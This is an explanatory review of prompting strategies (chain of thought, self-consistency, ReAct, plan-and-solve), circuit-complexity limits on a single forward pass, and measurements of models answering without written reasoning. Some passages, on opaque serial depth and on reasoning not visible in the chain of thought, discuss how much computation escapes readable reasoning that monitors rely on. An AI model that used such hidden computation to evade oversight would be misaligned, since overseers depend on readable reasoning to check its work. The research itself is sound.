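# Chain-of-thought, self-consistency, ReAct and plan-and-solve prompting: what each adds to a language model's single-pass reasoning, and at what cost

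## What is a single forward pass, and what do the four strategies add to it?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Given a prompt, such as a question, it writes a reply in small pieces, using the same fixed amount of computation, one forward pass, for each piece. That is enough for "What is the capital of France?" but often not for a word problem with four steps, at least when the model has to answer straight away. Since 2022, researchers have found ways around this limit without changing the model. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Self-consistency collects several chains of thought for one question and takes the most common final answer. Plan-and-solve prompting asks for a plan and then the solution. ReAct, a contraction of "reasoning" and "acting", lets the model look something up, read the result and continue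 from there.

How much each strategy helps depends on what the model can already do without it, which depends on the computation that produces a single token.

### Tokens, layers and passes

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number 616 is one token for some models and three, one per digit, for others. Each token becomes a long list of numbers (a vector), and the vectors go through a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to each position, and a second step then reworks each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into a probability for each possible next token.

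One run through the whole stack is a forward pass, and it yields one token. To get a sentence, the software picks a token, attaches it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a special end token or hits a length limit. A reply of m tokens therefore takes m forward passes, one after another, as Kurtulush (2026) notes in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. (In practice the software stores its intermediate results for earlier positions, so each new pass only has to work out the newest one.)

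Developers fix the number of layers when they design a model. The three open models in Kurtulush's experiments have 28, 32 and 64 layers. Each model uses the same number of layers whether it is predicting the next word of a greeting or the first digit of the answer to a competition problem. Kurtulush quotes Nye and colleagues, who wrote in an earlier paper that a model answering in one pass "cannot adapt the amount of compute".

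### Choosing the next token

A pass ends in probabilities, and the software still has to choose. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives (near enough) the same reply every time. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. If the model gives token i the score z_i, the probability of drawing it is

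p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three candidates have scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.7 they are about 77%, 18% and 4%. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 100%, which is why papers write "temperature 0" for greedy decoding. Researchers tend to use greedy decoding for a single attempt and a higher temperature when they want attempts that differ. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used T = 0 for a single guess and T = 0.7 for a hundred guesses at the same problem.

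### Where the strategies came from

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question for the model to imitate. The terms became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. The word "learners" is a little misleading, because the examples do not change the model's weights.

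Chain-of-thought prompting began as a small edit to the few-shot prompt. Earlier work had trained models to write intermediate steps, but Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got the same behaviour without training by rewriting the example answers. An ordinary prompt answered a question about tennis balls with "The answer is 11", while theirs worked through the balls and cans first. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with "Let's think step by step". Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency as a replacement for greedy decoding in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced ReAct in *ReAct*. In May 2023, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023)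 introduced plan-and-solve in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* to stop zero-shot chains of thought from skipping steps.

### One problem under each strategy

Cobbe and colleagues give this sample problem from their dataset. Mrs. Lim's cows produced 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning and 82 in the evening. This morning they produced 18 fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk in the afternoon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn at $3.50 a gallon?

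The solution has four steps, and each step after the first needs the previous result: 50 gallons this morning, 200 in total, 176 sold, $616 earned. The number of steps that must be done in sequence is the problem's serial depth, which is four here. The replies in the table are made-up examples in the formats of the original papers.

| Strategy | What the model gets besides the question | What comes back |
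|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | An instruction to give only the final number | 616, or some wrong number |
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | This morning: 68 − 18 = 50. Total: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200. Sold: 200 − 24 = 176. Revenue: 176 × 3.50 = 616. |
| Self-consistency | The chain-of-thought prompt, run five times at T = 0.7 | Five chains of thought ending in 616, 441, 616, 700 and 616. A few lines of code count the answers and return 616. |
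| Plan-and-solve | An instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out | Plan: find this morning's milk, add the three milkings, subtract what is left, multiply by the price. Then the same four calculations. |
| ReAct | A search tool and some examples of how to use it; the question omits the price | Thought: she sold 176 gallons, and the price is missing. Action: search for the dairy's price list. Observation: $3.50 a gallon. Thought: 176 × 3.50 = 616. Action: finish with 616. |

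When a model answers directly, it has to complete all four steps in the single forward pass that produces the first digit of the answer. With a chain of thought, it only has to do one subtraction in the pass that produces "50". In a later pass it can use the 50 already in the text and only has to add, and the remaining steps are divided the same way. The chain in the table is about 50 tokens long, so a 28-layer model runs about 1,400 layers in sequence to write it, compared with 28 for the first token of a direct answer.

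Plan-and-solve adds passes in the same way and uses some of them to write a plan. The original prompt begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan", and a longer version also tells the model to extract the relevant variables and take care with arithmetic. The model writes the plan and the solution in the same response, without tools. A plan-and-execute agent, which is easily confused with plan-and-solve, is a program that calls a model separately to plan, to carry out steps with tools and to revise the plan.

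Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. It doesn't improve any single chain, and it relies on wrong chains going wrong in different ways. In the table, 441 comes from forgetting this morning's milk and 700 from charging for the 24 gallons she kept, and neither error gets enough votes to win. In symbols, if a_i is the final answer of chain i, the method returns the answer a that maximises Σ_i 1(a_i = a), where 1(·) is one for a match and zero otherwise. Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40 chains per question in their main experiments. The temperature must be above zero, since greedy decoding would produce the same chain 40 times. The answers must also be ones a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters.

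The table's ReAct row uses an altered question because the original contains every number it needs, so a search tool would not help. Yao and colleagues built the method for questions where facts are missing. Their model could search Wikipedia for a page and get its first five sentences, look up a phrase within the page, or finish with an answer. One of the demonstrations in their prompt asks for the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first search returns an opening that doesn't mention the eastern sector. Looking up that phrase gives the High Plains, a search for "High Plains" returns an ambiguous page, and a narrower search returns 1,800 to 7,000 feet. That last query depended on the results of the earlier steps. A thought in ReAct has no effect on the outside world and only adds to the text that the model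 reads at the next step, while an action also brings back an observation.

All four strategies leave the forward pass unchanged. The weights and the number of layers stay the same, and each token still passes through the layers once. Chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve prompting add passes that can build on one another. Self-consistency adds whole sampled responses, and ReAct adds both further passes and information that was in neither the prompt nor the model. All four use more tokens and take more time.

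### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with known answers, carry much of the evidence on these strategies.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems like Mrs. Lim's, each with two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 5. Many studies use a 500-question subset, MATH-500.
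- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and mostly tests knowledge.
- HotpotQA, from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has 113,000 questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- FEVER, from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, has 185,445 claims that a system must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
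- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems, with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each to check the code.

HotpotQA and FEVER test different abilities depending on whether the model is given the supporting passages. Yao and colleagues gave it only the question or claim, so it had to recall the facts or look them up.

### Three meanings of "single-pass"

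A single pass is literally one forward pass, which produces one token. Few answers fit in one token, though the letter of an MMLU option does. Other people use "single-pass" to mean one call to the model, with one request and one response of any length. Kurtulush allowed chains of thought up to 2,048 tokens, so one call could take 2,048 forward passes.

In the usage that matters for measuring reasoning, which lies between these, the model gives a short answer with no written reasoning before it. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses "single forward pass" loosely in this sense. From here on, direct answering means making the model answer immediately (many papers call this "no-CoT"), and single-pass accuracy is its accuracy when it does so.

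Language models often write out reasoning even when asked for only the final answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open-weight models that instruction. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and the share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. A second model, used as a judge, classified 63% of a sample of those long replies as containing reasoning. The paper also reviewed 20 earlier comparisons and found that 16 had done nothing to prevent this, so their "direct" scores could already include some of the benefit being measured.

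Researchers therefore make models answer without reasoning first. Kurtulush cut replies off at 32 tokens on GSM8K and MMLU and at 64 on MATH. HumanEval needed a limit of 256 because a working function does not fit in a few tokens, so it is the least strict of these tests. Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and allowed at most 16 more tokens. Greenblatt told models to give "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number", and also started the reply with "Answer:" for Anthropic's models, which allowed this, and ended the prompt with "Answer:" for the others.

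A length cap alone doesn't always stop a model from writing out its working. Thirty-two tokens are more than enough for the running totals of Mrs. Lim's problem (50, 200, 176), so a terse model could still include them. This seems to be rare at 16 tokens. In the sample that Ariel and colleagues checked, at most 1% of replies that short contained a step towards the answer. Starting the reply for the model further reduces the chance that it includes working.

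Forcing a model to answer without written reasoning can also underestimate what it can do in a single pass. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one, and the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, blocked written reasoning with tailored prompts and restrictions on the output format. They warn that such unfamiliar conditions may lower scores, and they treat their estimates as a lower bound on what the models can work out without written reasoning.

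## What can one forward pass not compute?

If a model fails a multi-step problem when answering directly, another model of the same size with better training might still succeed. To find out whether any model of that size could, researchers use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, whatever the method. They treat the forward pass as a circuit and work out what no circuit of that shape can compute.

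### A forward pass is a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into an answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to answer. Depth is therefore the number of steps that must happen one after another, even when all the others run in parallel.

In a forward pass, each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time. A longer prompt adds parallel work, which makes the equivalent circuit wider but not deeper, because the number of layers is fixed. Complexity theorists call this constant depth because the depth doesn't grow with the input length n.

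Attention can combine information from every earlier position in one layer, so a circuit that models it needs gates that accept any number of inputs. In the three classes of circuit relevant here, the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Examples of what it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT with any number of inputs | Constant | Adding two n-bit numbers |
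| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Constant | Counting, sorting, multiplication, division |
| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT with at most two inputs | Grows with log n | Evaluating any logical formula |

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single step. AC0 circuits have no such gate, and they provably can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

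Which class a transformer falls into depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) proves that with a fixed number of bits, one pass stays within AC0. If the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, the pass can count, and the limit becomes TC0. Most theoretical work uses this more generous setting. The paper's TC0 limit covers fixed-point numbers. It leaves open whether the limit also holds for floating-point numbers, which real models use, when the model rounds after every addition.

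Unless stated otherwise, the limits below for models that can count assume that TC0 circuits can't do everything NC1 circuits can. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), there is no proven strong lower bound even for majority-type circuits of depth three.

### What written steps add

Li and colleagues' main theorem is that a constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens before answering can compute anything a circuit with T gates can compute. Their construction uses one token per gate. The position encoding (the vector that marks a token's place in the text) stores the type of the next gate and which two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those two values, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes that bit as its next token. The next pass can then use the bit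 from its first layer on, so the circuit can be as deep as the chain is long.

A chain of only about log n tokens adds nothing in this sense. The number of possible chains is at most a fixed power of n, so a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. One was permutation composition, where the model has to apply a list of rearrangements to five objects in order. If the objects start as A B C D E, rotating the first three one place to the left gives B C A D E. Doing the same to the last three gives B C D E A. Swapping the first two and also the last two gives C B D A E. The same three moves in reverse order give A E B D C, so counting how often each move occurs isn't enough.

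In iterated squaring, the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime. Starting from 2 with the prime 11, the results are 4, 5 and 3. In the third task, the model computes the output of a random logical circuit. The fourth, modular addition, is the easy comparison, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Li and colleagues compared models trained to write out partial results with models that answered in one pass. To make the comparison fair, they also gave some of the one-pass models the partial results during training, as targets to predict at each input position. On permutation composition, the one-pass models mostly scored around 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. With a chain, a single layer was enough for iterated squaring. The gap was much smaller on modular addition, which shallow one-pass models could do at moderate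 lengths.

### The ceiling of a task

Many tasks fall between "a pass can do it" and "a pass can't", because a circuit may get some inputs right and not others. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling_n(d, s) = max over circuits C of depth ≤ d and size ≤ n^s of Pr[C(x) = y(x)]

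Here x is a random input of length n and y(x) is its correct answer. The definition fixes the depth d and the size exponent s in advance because, at any one input length, a big enough circuit could be a lookup table of all the answers. The definition is about how well circuits with fixed d and s do as inputs get longer.

The card moves above are all even permutations, each equivalent to an even number of swaps. There are 60 even permutations of five objects, and they form a group called A5. For a long random sequence from A5, the ceiling on accuracy is 1/60, no better than guessing. He et al. derive this from a 2013 theorem by Miles and Viola, and the result depends on the TC0 conjecture.

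If the sequence can include odd permutations too, there are 120 possible results, but the ceiling is still 1/60, twice the rate of guessing. A circuit can rule out half of the results by counting the odd moves to determine whether the result is odd or even. The ceiling also depends on how often each input occurs. If nearly every sequence from A5 contains at most three moves other than "do nothing", a shallow circuit can find those moves and multiply them, so the ceiling is close to 100%.

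A circuit can compute the product by multiplying neighbouring pairs, then neighbouring results, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 elements. The number of rounds grows with the length of the sequence, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A chain of thought that writes the running product after each element needs only one multiplication per token, at any length.

### Three theorems about the chain

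He et al. prove three theorems from one lemma. The lemma is that a procedure that runs the model a constant number of times is still a shallow circuit, and so has the same limits as a single pass, because the depths of the passes add up to another constant. Five passes through a 28-layer model make 140 layers, however long the input is.

The first theorem, necessity, is about erasing the chain. Suppose a model writes its chain, and someone replaces it with filler or a copy of the question before the model answers. The answer now depends only on the question and the replacement, so the passes that wrote the original chain have no effect on it. Only a shallow step that produces the replacement and one pass that produces the answer remain, so the accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

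The Depth theorem implies that a shallow circuit can't closely imitate the chains of a model that is accurate on long products from A5. Replacing the model's chains with the circuit's would change the accuracy by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of chains, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The accuracy with the circuit's chains can't exceed the ceiling of 0.017, so if the model gets 90%, the distance must be at least 0.90 − 0.017, or about 0.88.

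Locality means that some shallow circuit can get the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does. It holds because the model produces its answer in one pass after finishing the chain, and that pass is itself a shallow circuit. Any long serial computation must therefore happen while the model is writing the chain. None of these theorems requires the chain to be readable or to be an accurate account of how the model got its answer.

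### Small transformers with and without a chain

To test this, He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on products of 8 to 128 elements. The four-layer models that learned to write the running product reached 100% accuracy on A5 at every length. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains, scoring 71% to 80% with them and 1.4% to 1.9% without.

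Other models learned to answer in one pass, with the correct running product as the training target at every position. Their accuracy collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, while the eight-layer model still reached 89% at 64. The models could keep track of the product for about the first 8 elements of a sequence with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

So one layer can do the work of many serial steps. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) also showed this for a task where the model must follow a chain of k references through a text. They proved that a number of layers proportional to log k is enough, and the transformers they trained on the task followed that threshold. You therefore can't tell whether a model can solve a problem in one pass by comparing the problem's serial depth with the model's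 layer count.

Training can leave a model far below the ceiling. He and colleagues included a group whose products a shallow circuit can compute exactly (A4 × Z5, also with 60 elements). The one-pass models got only 25% on products of 128 elements from this group, because they learned the part of the answer that depends on counts and guessed the rest. In another test, four-layer models that wrote only every second running product, or fewer, did no better than guessing. That can't be a limit of the forward pass, since multiplying two elements is a table lookup.

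### Erasing the chain of a reasoning model

He and colleagues also gave the A5 problem in words to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed the rotations to apply and included the tables for looking up each result. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% on sequences of four rotations and 29% on sequences of eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model got more than 3% at any length.

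This drop fits the theorems, but they may not be its cause, because accuracy also fell to the guessing rate on the two groups of comparison tasks, whose ceiling is 100%. The researchers had predicted almost no drop there. On a task that only required counting marked items, filler cut the largest model's accuracy from 97% to 17% when the prompt was long. These models solve such problems by writing out the steps even when a shallower method exists, and they can't switch to that method without the chain.

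The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. They used MATH-500 and two years of AIME, a hard American school competition. They erased each model's chain of thought and forced it to answer at once. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points across the four models, leaving it between 13% and 33%, with the largest model highest. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one.

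He and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of the benchmark that the models can solve without serial computation. The evidence shows only how much these models rely on their chains. Nobody knows the single-pass ceiling for MATH or AIME, and the counting task shows that accuracy can fall sharply even when that ceiling is 100%.

The experiments that changed the chain without erasing it fit Locality better. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the sentence stating the answer was still intact. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. Given only the first half of its chains on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B got 33% right, and 38% of those half-chains already contained the answer. Given three quarters of each chain, it got 60%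 right, and 68% of the shortened chains contained the answer. The model could rarely finish the remaining work in the final pass.

### Counting the depth of a particular model

In the theorems, 28 layers and 64 layers both count as "constant depth". Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the depth of a specific model. They are interested in monitoring, because people can check any long piece of reasoning that a model has to write down. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person could read, such as a token.

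The calculation adds up the gates along the longest path from a readable output back to the nearest readable inputs. An operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, counts as 1, and so does a function of a single number. Adding m numbers counts as log2 m, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs. For example, in a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, the first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function (2). The second needs a multiplication, a sum of four numbers and an activation function (1 + 2 + 1 = 4). The output needs a multiplication and a sum of four numbers (1 + 2 = 3), so the total is 9.

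For Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, the depth of one layer is

45 + 7 log2 D + 2 log2 H + log2 F + 2 log2 T

where D = 1,152 is the length of each token's vector, H = 256 the size of an attention head, F = 6,912 the width of the layer's feed-forward part and T the number of tokens that attention can reach. With the logarithms rounded up to 11, 8 and 13, this is 151 + 2 log2 T. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, so each of those has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text. Together the layers come to 4,322 + 8 log2 T, and the steps before and after them add 48. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the total is 4,490.

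In this count a longer prompt adds some depth, because every gate has at most two inputs, but doubling the prompt adds only 8. The figure of 4,490 doesn't mean that the model can take that many reasoning steps in one forward pass, because rescaling a single vector, which each layer does several times, already adds 17 to the depth. The figure is also an upper bound, since finding the shallowest circuit that does the same job is usually impractical.

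The measure is more useful for comparing designs. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has a depth of 11,662. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, depth grows with the length of the text. Depth also grows with each step in which a model feeds back internal vectors that people can't read instead of writing tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are shallower than ordinary ones. Their automatic calculator gave 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but the first has 28 layers and the second has 48, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

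### Do the theorems apply at ordinary prompt lengths?

The ceiling theorems hold for "sufficiently large" inputs but don't specify how large. A result with an explicit formula makes it possible to check whether a given input is large enough. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved a limit on multi-layer models without assuming any conjecture. An earlier proof, in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), covered only a single layer.

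In Chen and colleagues' task, the prompt contains L functions written out as tables, followed by a query. To answer it, the model looks up a value in one table, uses the result to look up a value in the next, and so on. Each step after the first also needs a number from the query. They proved that a model with L layers can't do this for every input if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. One extra layer is enough to solve the task with a small model, and so is a single layer that writes out L intermediate results.

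The proof treats stretches of the prompt as players who exchange messages, with one round per layer and a limit on message size that depends on H × d × p. Each position can use only the text before it. Because the query comes last, the positions that hold the tables can't select the entries it will need, and the lookups have to happen at the end of the prompt, one table at a time. Chen and colleagues show that after each round, many different versions of the remaining tables produce exactly the same messages, so the model can't distinguish them. If every position could also use later text, about log L layers would be enough.

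Kurtulush solved the formula for n to find the shortest prompt at which it guarantees failure:

n* = (H × d × p)^(2^(4L))

Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and multiplying its 28 heads by their size of 128 and its 16 bits of precision gives 57,344. With these values, the formula requires a prompt of about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, whereas the benchmark prompts had between 100 and 1,000. Even a one-layer model of the same width would need a prompt of about 10^76 tokens. Much of this length comes from the exponent in the proof, which shrinks very quickly as layers are added, so the true limit could be far lower. So far, though, neither this formula nor the ceiling theorems prove that a current model can't solve an eight-step word problem in one pass.

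At ordinary lengths, the theory is better at predicting patterns than at setting limits. It predicts that direct answering gets worse as a problem's serial depth grows, that extra layers let a model handle greater depth before it fails, and that writing out the steps largely prevents the failure. He and colleagues saw all three effects in their small transformers. Kurtulush found that single-pass accuracy also fell with serial depth on real benchmarks, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed nearly level.

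The theory also separates methods that add depth from those that only add width. Filler tokens have fixed content, so they give the model more parallel computation but no intermediate results to build on. Voting over many direct answers has the same limitation, because the attempts are independent and a constant-depth circuit can count the votes.

Much less has been proved about how long a chain needs to be. Li et al. proved that about log n tokens aren't enough to get past the limit of a single pass. He et al. conjecture that products of elements of A5 need a chain almost as long as the sequence, roughly n / log n tokens or more. In practice, models can fail much sooner. With reasoning capped at 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the rotation problem fell from 62% with four rotations to 7.5% with twelve. Twelve table lookups should fit easily within that limit, so the cause is more likely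 mistakes or long-winded reasoning than a shortage of serial steps.

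## How accurate are models that must answer at once, and can a prompt raise that?

The circuit theorems give no usable limit for a current model at ordinary prompt lengths, so researchers have to measure single-pass accuracy. Standard benchmarks are now poorly suited to this. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answering directly, got 80% to 90% of problems right on MATH and on past papers of the AIME and the AMC (the contest that leads to it). It did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones, whereas a model that works out its answers should do worse on hard ones. Greenblatt took this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the training data contained the problems and their answers.

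### Two new test sets

Greenblatt built two sets to avoid this. One has 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests, and about 40 from a tournament held after the model's training data ended. Most of the sources don't print the answers next to the problems, so a model that has seen a problem may not have seen its answer. On this set, accuracy falls smoothly as difficulty rises. Greenblatt still couldn't rule out some contamination, and thought more than 2% of the answer key was probably wrong.

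The other set has 3,000 arithmetic expressions that a program generated, so there was nothing to memorise. Each has five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means dividing and rounding down.

The prompt gave ten solved problems from the same set, each with only a number as its answer, and then asked for the next answer immediately. Opus 4.5 got 45% of the competition problems and 46% of the arithmetic problems right. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it got 90.6% of the competition problems right.

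Forty-five per cent is still a lot of these problems to solve without writing anything down. With the help of repeats (described below), Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but it miscounted the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. A follow-up, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025), estimated that Opus 4.5 solves half of the problems that would take a typical AIME qualifier about 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's own guesses, so the trend is more informative than the 3.5-minute figure.

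### Repeating the problem and adding filler

Greenblatt then tried two changes to the prompt that add no information. The first repeats the problem several times. The second puts filler after the problem, usually a count such as "1 2 3 …" up to 300, with a note that the filler gives the model extra space to process the problem.

Repeating the problem and adding a count up to some number both raised accuracy. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 46% with one copy of the problem, 55% with two, 58% with three and 60% with ten. Going up to forty copies made no further difference. Counting to 30 gave 56% and counting to 100 gave 59%, but counting to 1,000 gave only 55%. On the competition problems, five copies or a count to 300 each raised accuracy from 45% to 51% (about 53 more problems out of 907). Greenblatt compared the same problems with and without the change, and chance is a very unlikely explanation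 for the gain (p below one in a million). The gain is about an eighth of the gap between the scores without and with reasoning.

A reader of the post suggested that the note about extra space might simply act as an instruction to try harder. Greenblatt tested this on the competition set. Filler without the note gave 50.4%, and filler that the prompt described as a distraction gave 51.1%, the same as the original wording. With the note but no filler, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as with neither. The type of filler also made little difference to Opus 4.5's accuracy, which was 50% with rows of dots and 51% with dummy Latin text.

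The results for other models were much less uniform. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Competition, direct | Five copies | Count to 300 | Arithmetic, direct | Ten copies | Count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | 53.7% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
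| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% |

The weakest models gain nothing from repeats or filler. Greenblatt thinks there is a fairly sharp threshold of ability above which repeats start to help, and that they then increase the length of problem a model can solve by a roughly constant factor of about 1.3. Filler seems to start helping more gradually. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, whose accuracy rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats.

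Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% on arithmetic with filler, although it gained 15 points from repeats, and 7 from filler on the competition problems. The test procedure may have caused the drop. Google doesn't let users switch off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), a later post on multi-step recall, reports that the Gemini models return reasoning much more often at some settings of filler and repeats. Some of the lost 21 points could therefore be responses marked wrong for containing reasoning, so the drop is weak evidence that filler harms the model's arithmetic.

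*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports a clear case of this with another model. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% on four-digit multiplication with ten solved examples. Filler made of a list of animals cut accuracy to about zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote very long replies. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

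Their main experiment gave 13 models a count from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 improved by 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication, close to Greenblatt's result. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gained 7 and 6 points on multiplication but nothing significant on arithmetic, and GLM-5 gained on neither. Opus 4.6 had the largest apparent gain, from 62% to 92% on arithmetic, but that result is unreliable. Anthropic doesn't let users write the start of that model's reply, and about 90% of its replies contained written reasoning when asked for filler. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, which probably left the easier problems. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, which scored 99.8% on arithmetic without any filler.

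### Why earlier studies found nothing

Before 2024, researchers had mostly concluded that putting filler before an answer didn't help. Wei and colleagues found no gain from a row of dots in 2022, and a 2023 study of Anthropic's Claude also found no benefit. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reported that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't benefit from counting or reciting the alphabet before answering. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often made mistakes in the filler.

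GPT-4 was the exception, gaining about 10 points on GSM8K but showing no clear gain on number sequences, greatest common divisors or long sums. The result also appeared with a second prompt, but nobody explained it at the time. One commenter suspected that strange-looking text changed which parts of the model handled the question. Greenblatt's later tests found no gain for GPT-4 on either new set, so the GSM8K result may have been specific to that benchmark or to the version of the model.

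The early and recent studies tested different models, so their results don't contradict each other. Nobody seems to have deliberately trained the newer models to use filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that earlier work had shown small transformers can learn to use filler, but only with training examples designed for the purpose.

### What happens at the extra positions

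The proposed explanation for the gains is that a longer prompt gives the model more parallel computation to use. A filler token needs little processing itself, so the layers can work on the problem at that position, and the position that produces the answer can then retrieve the results through attention.

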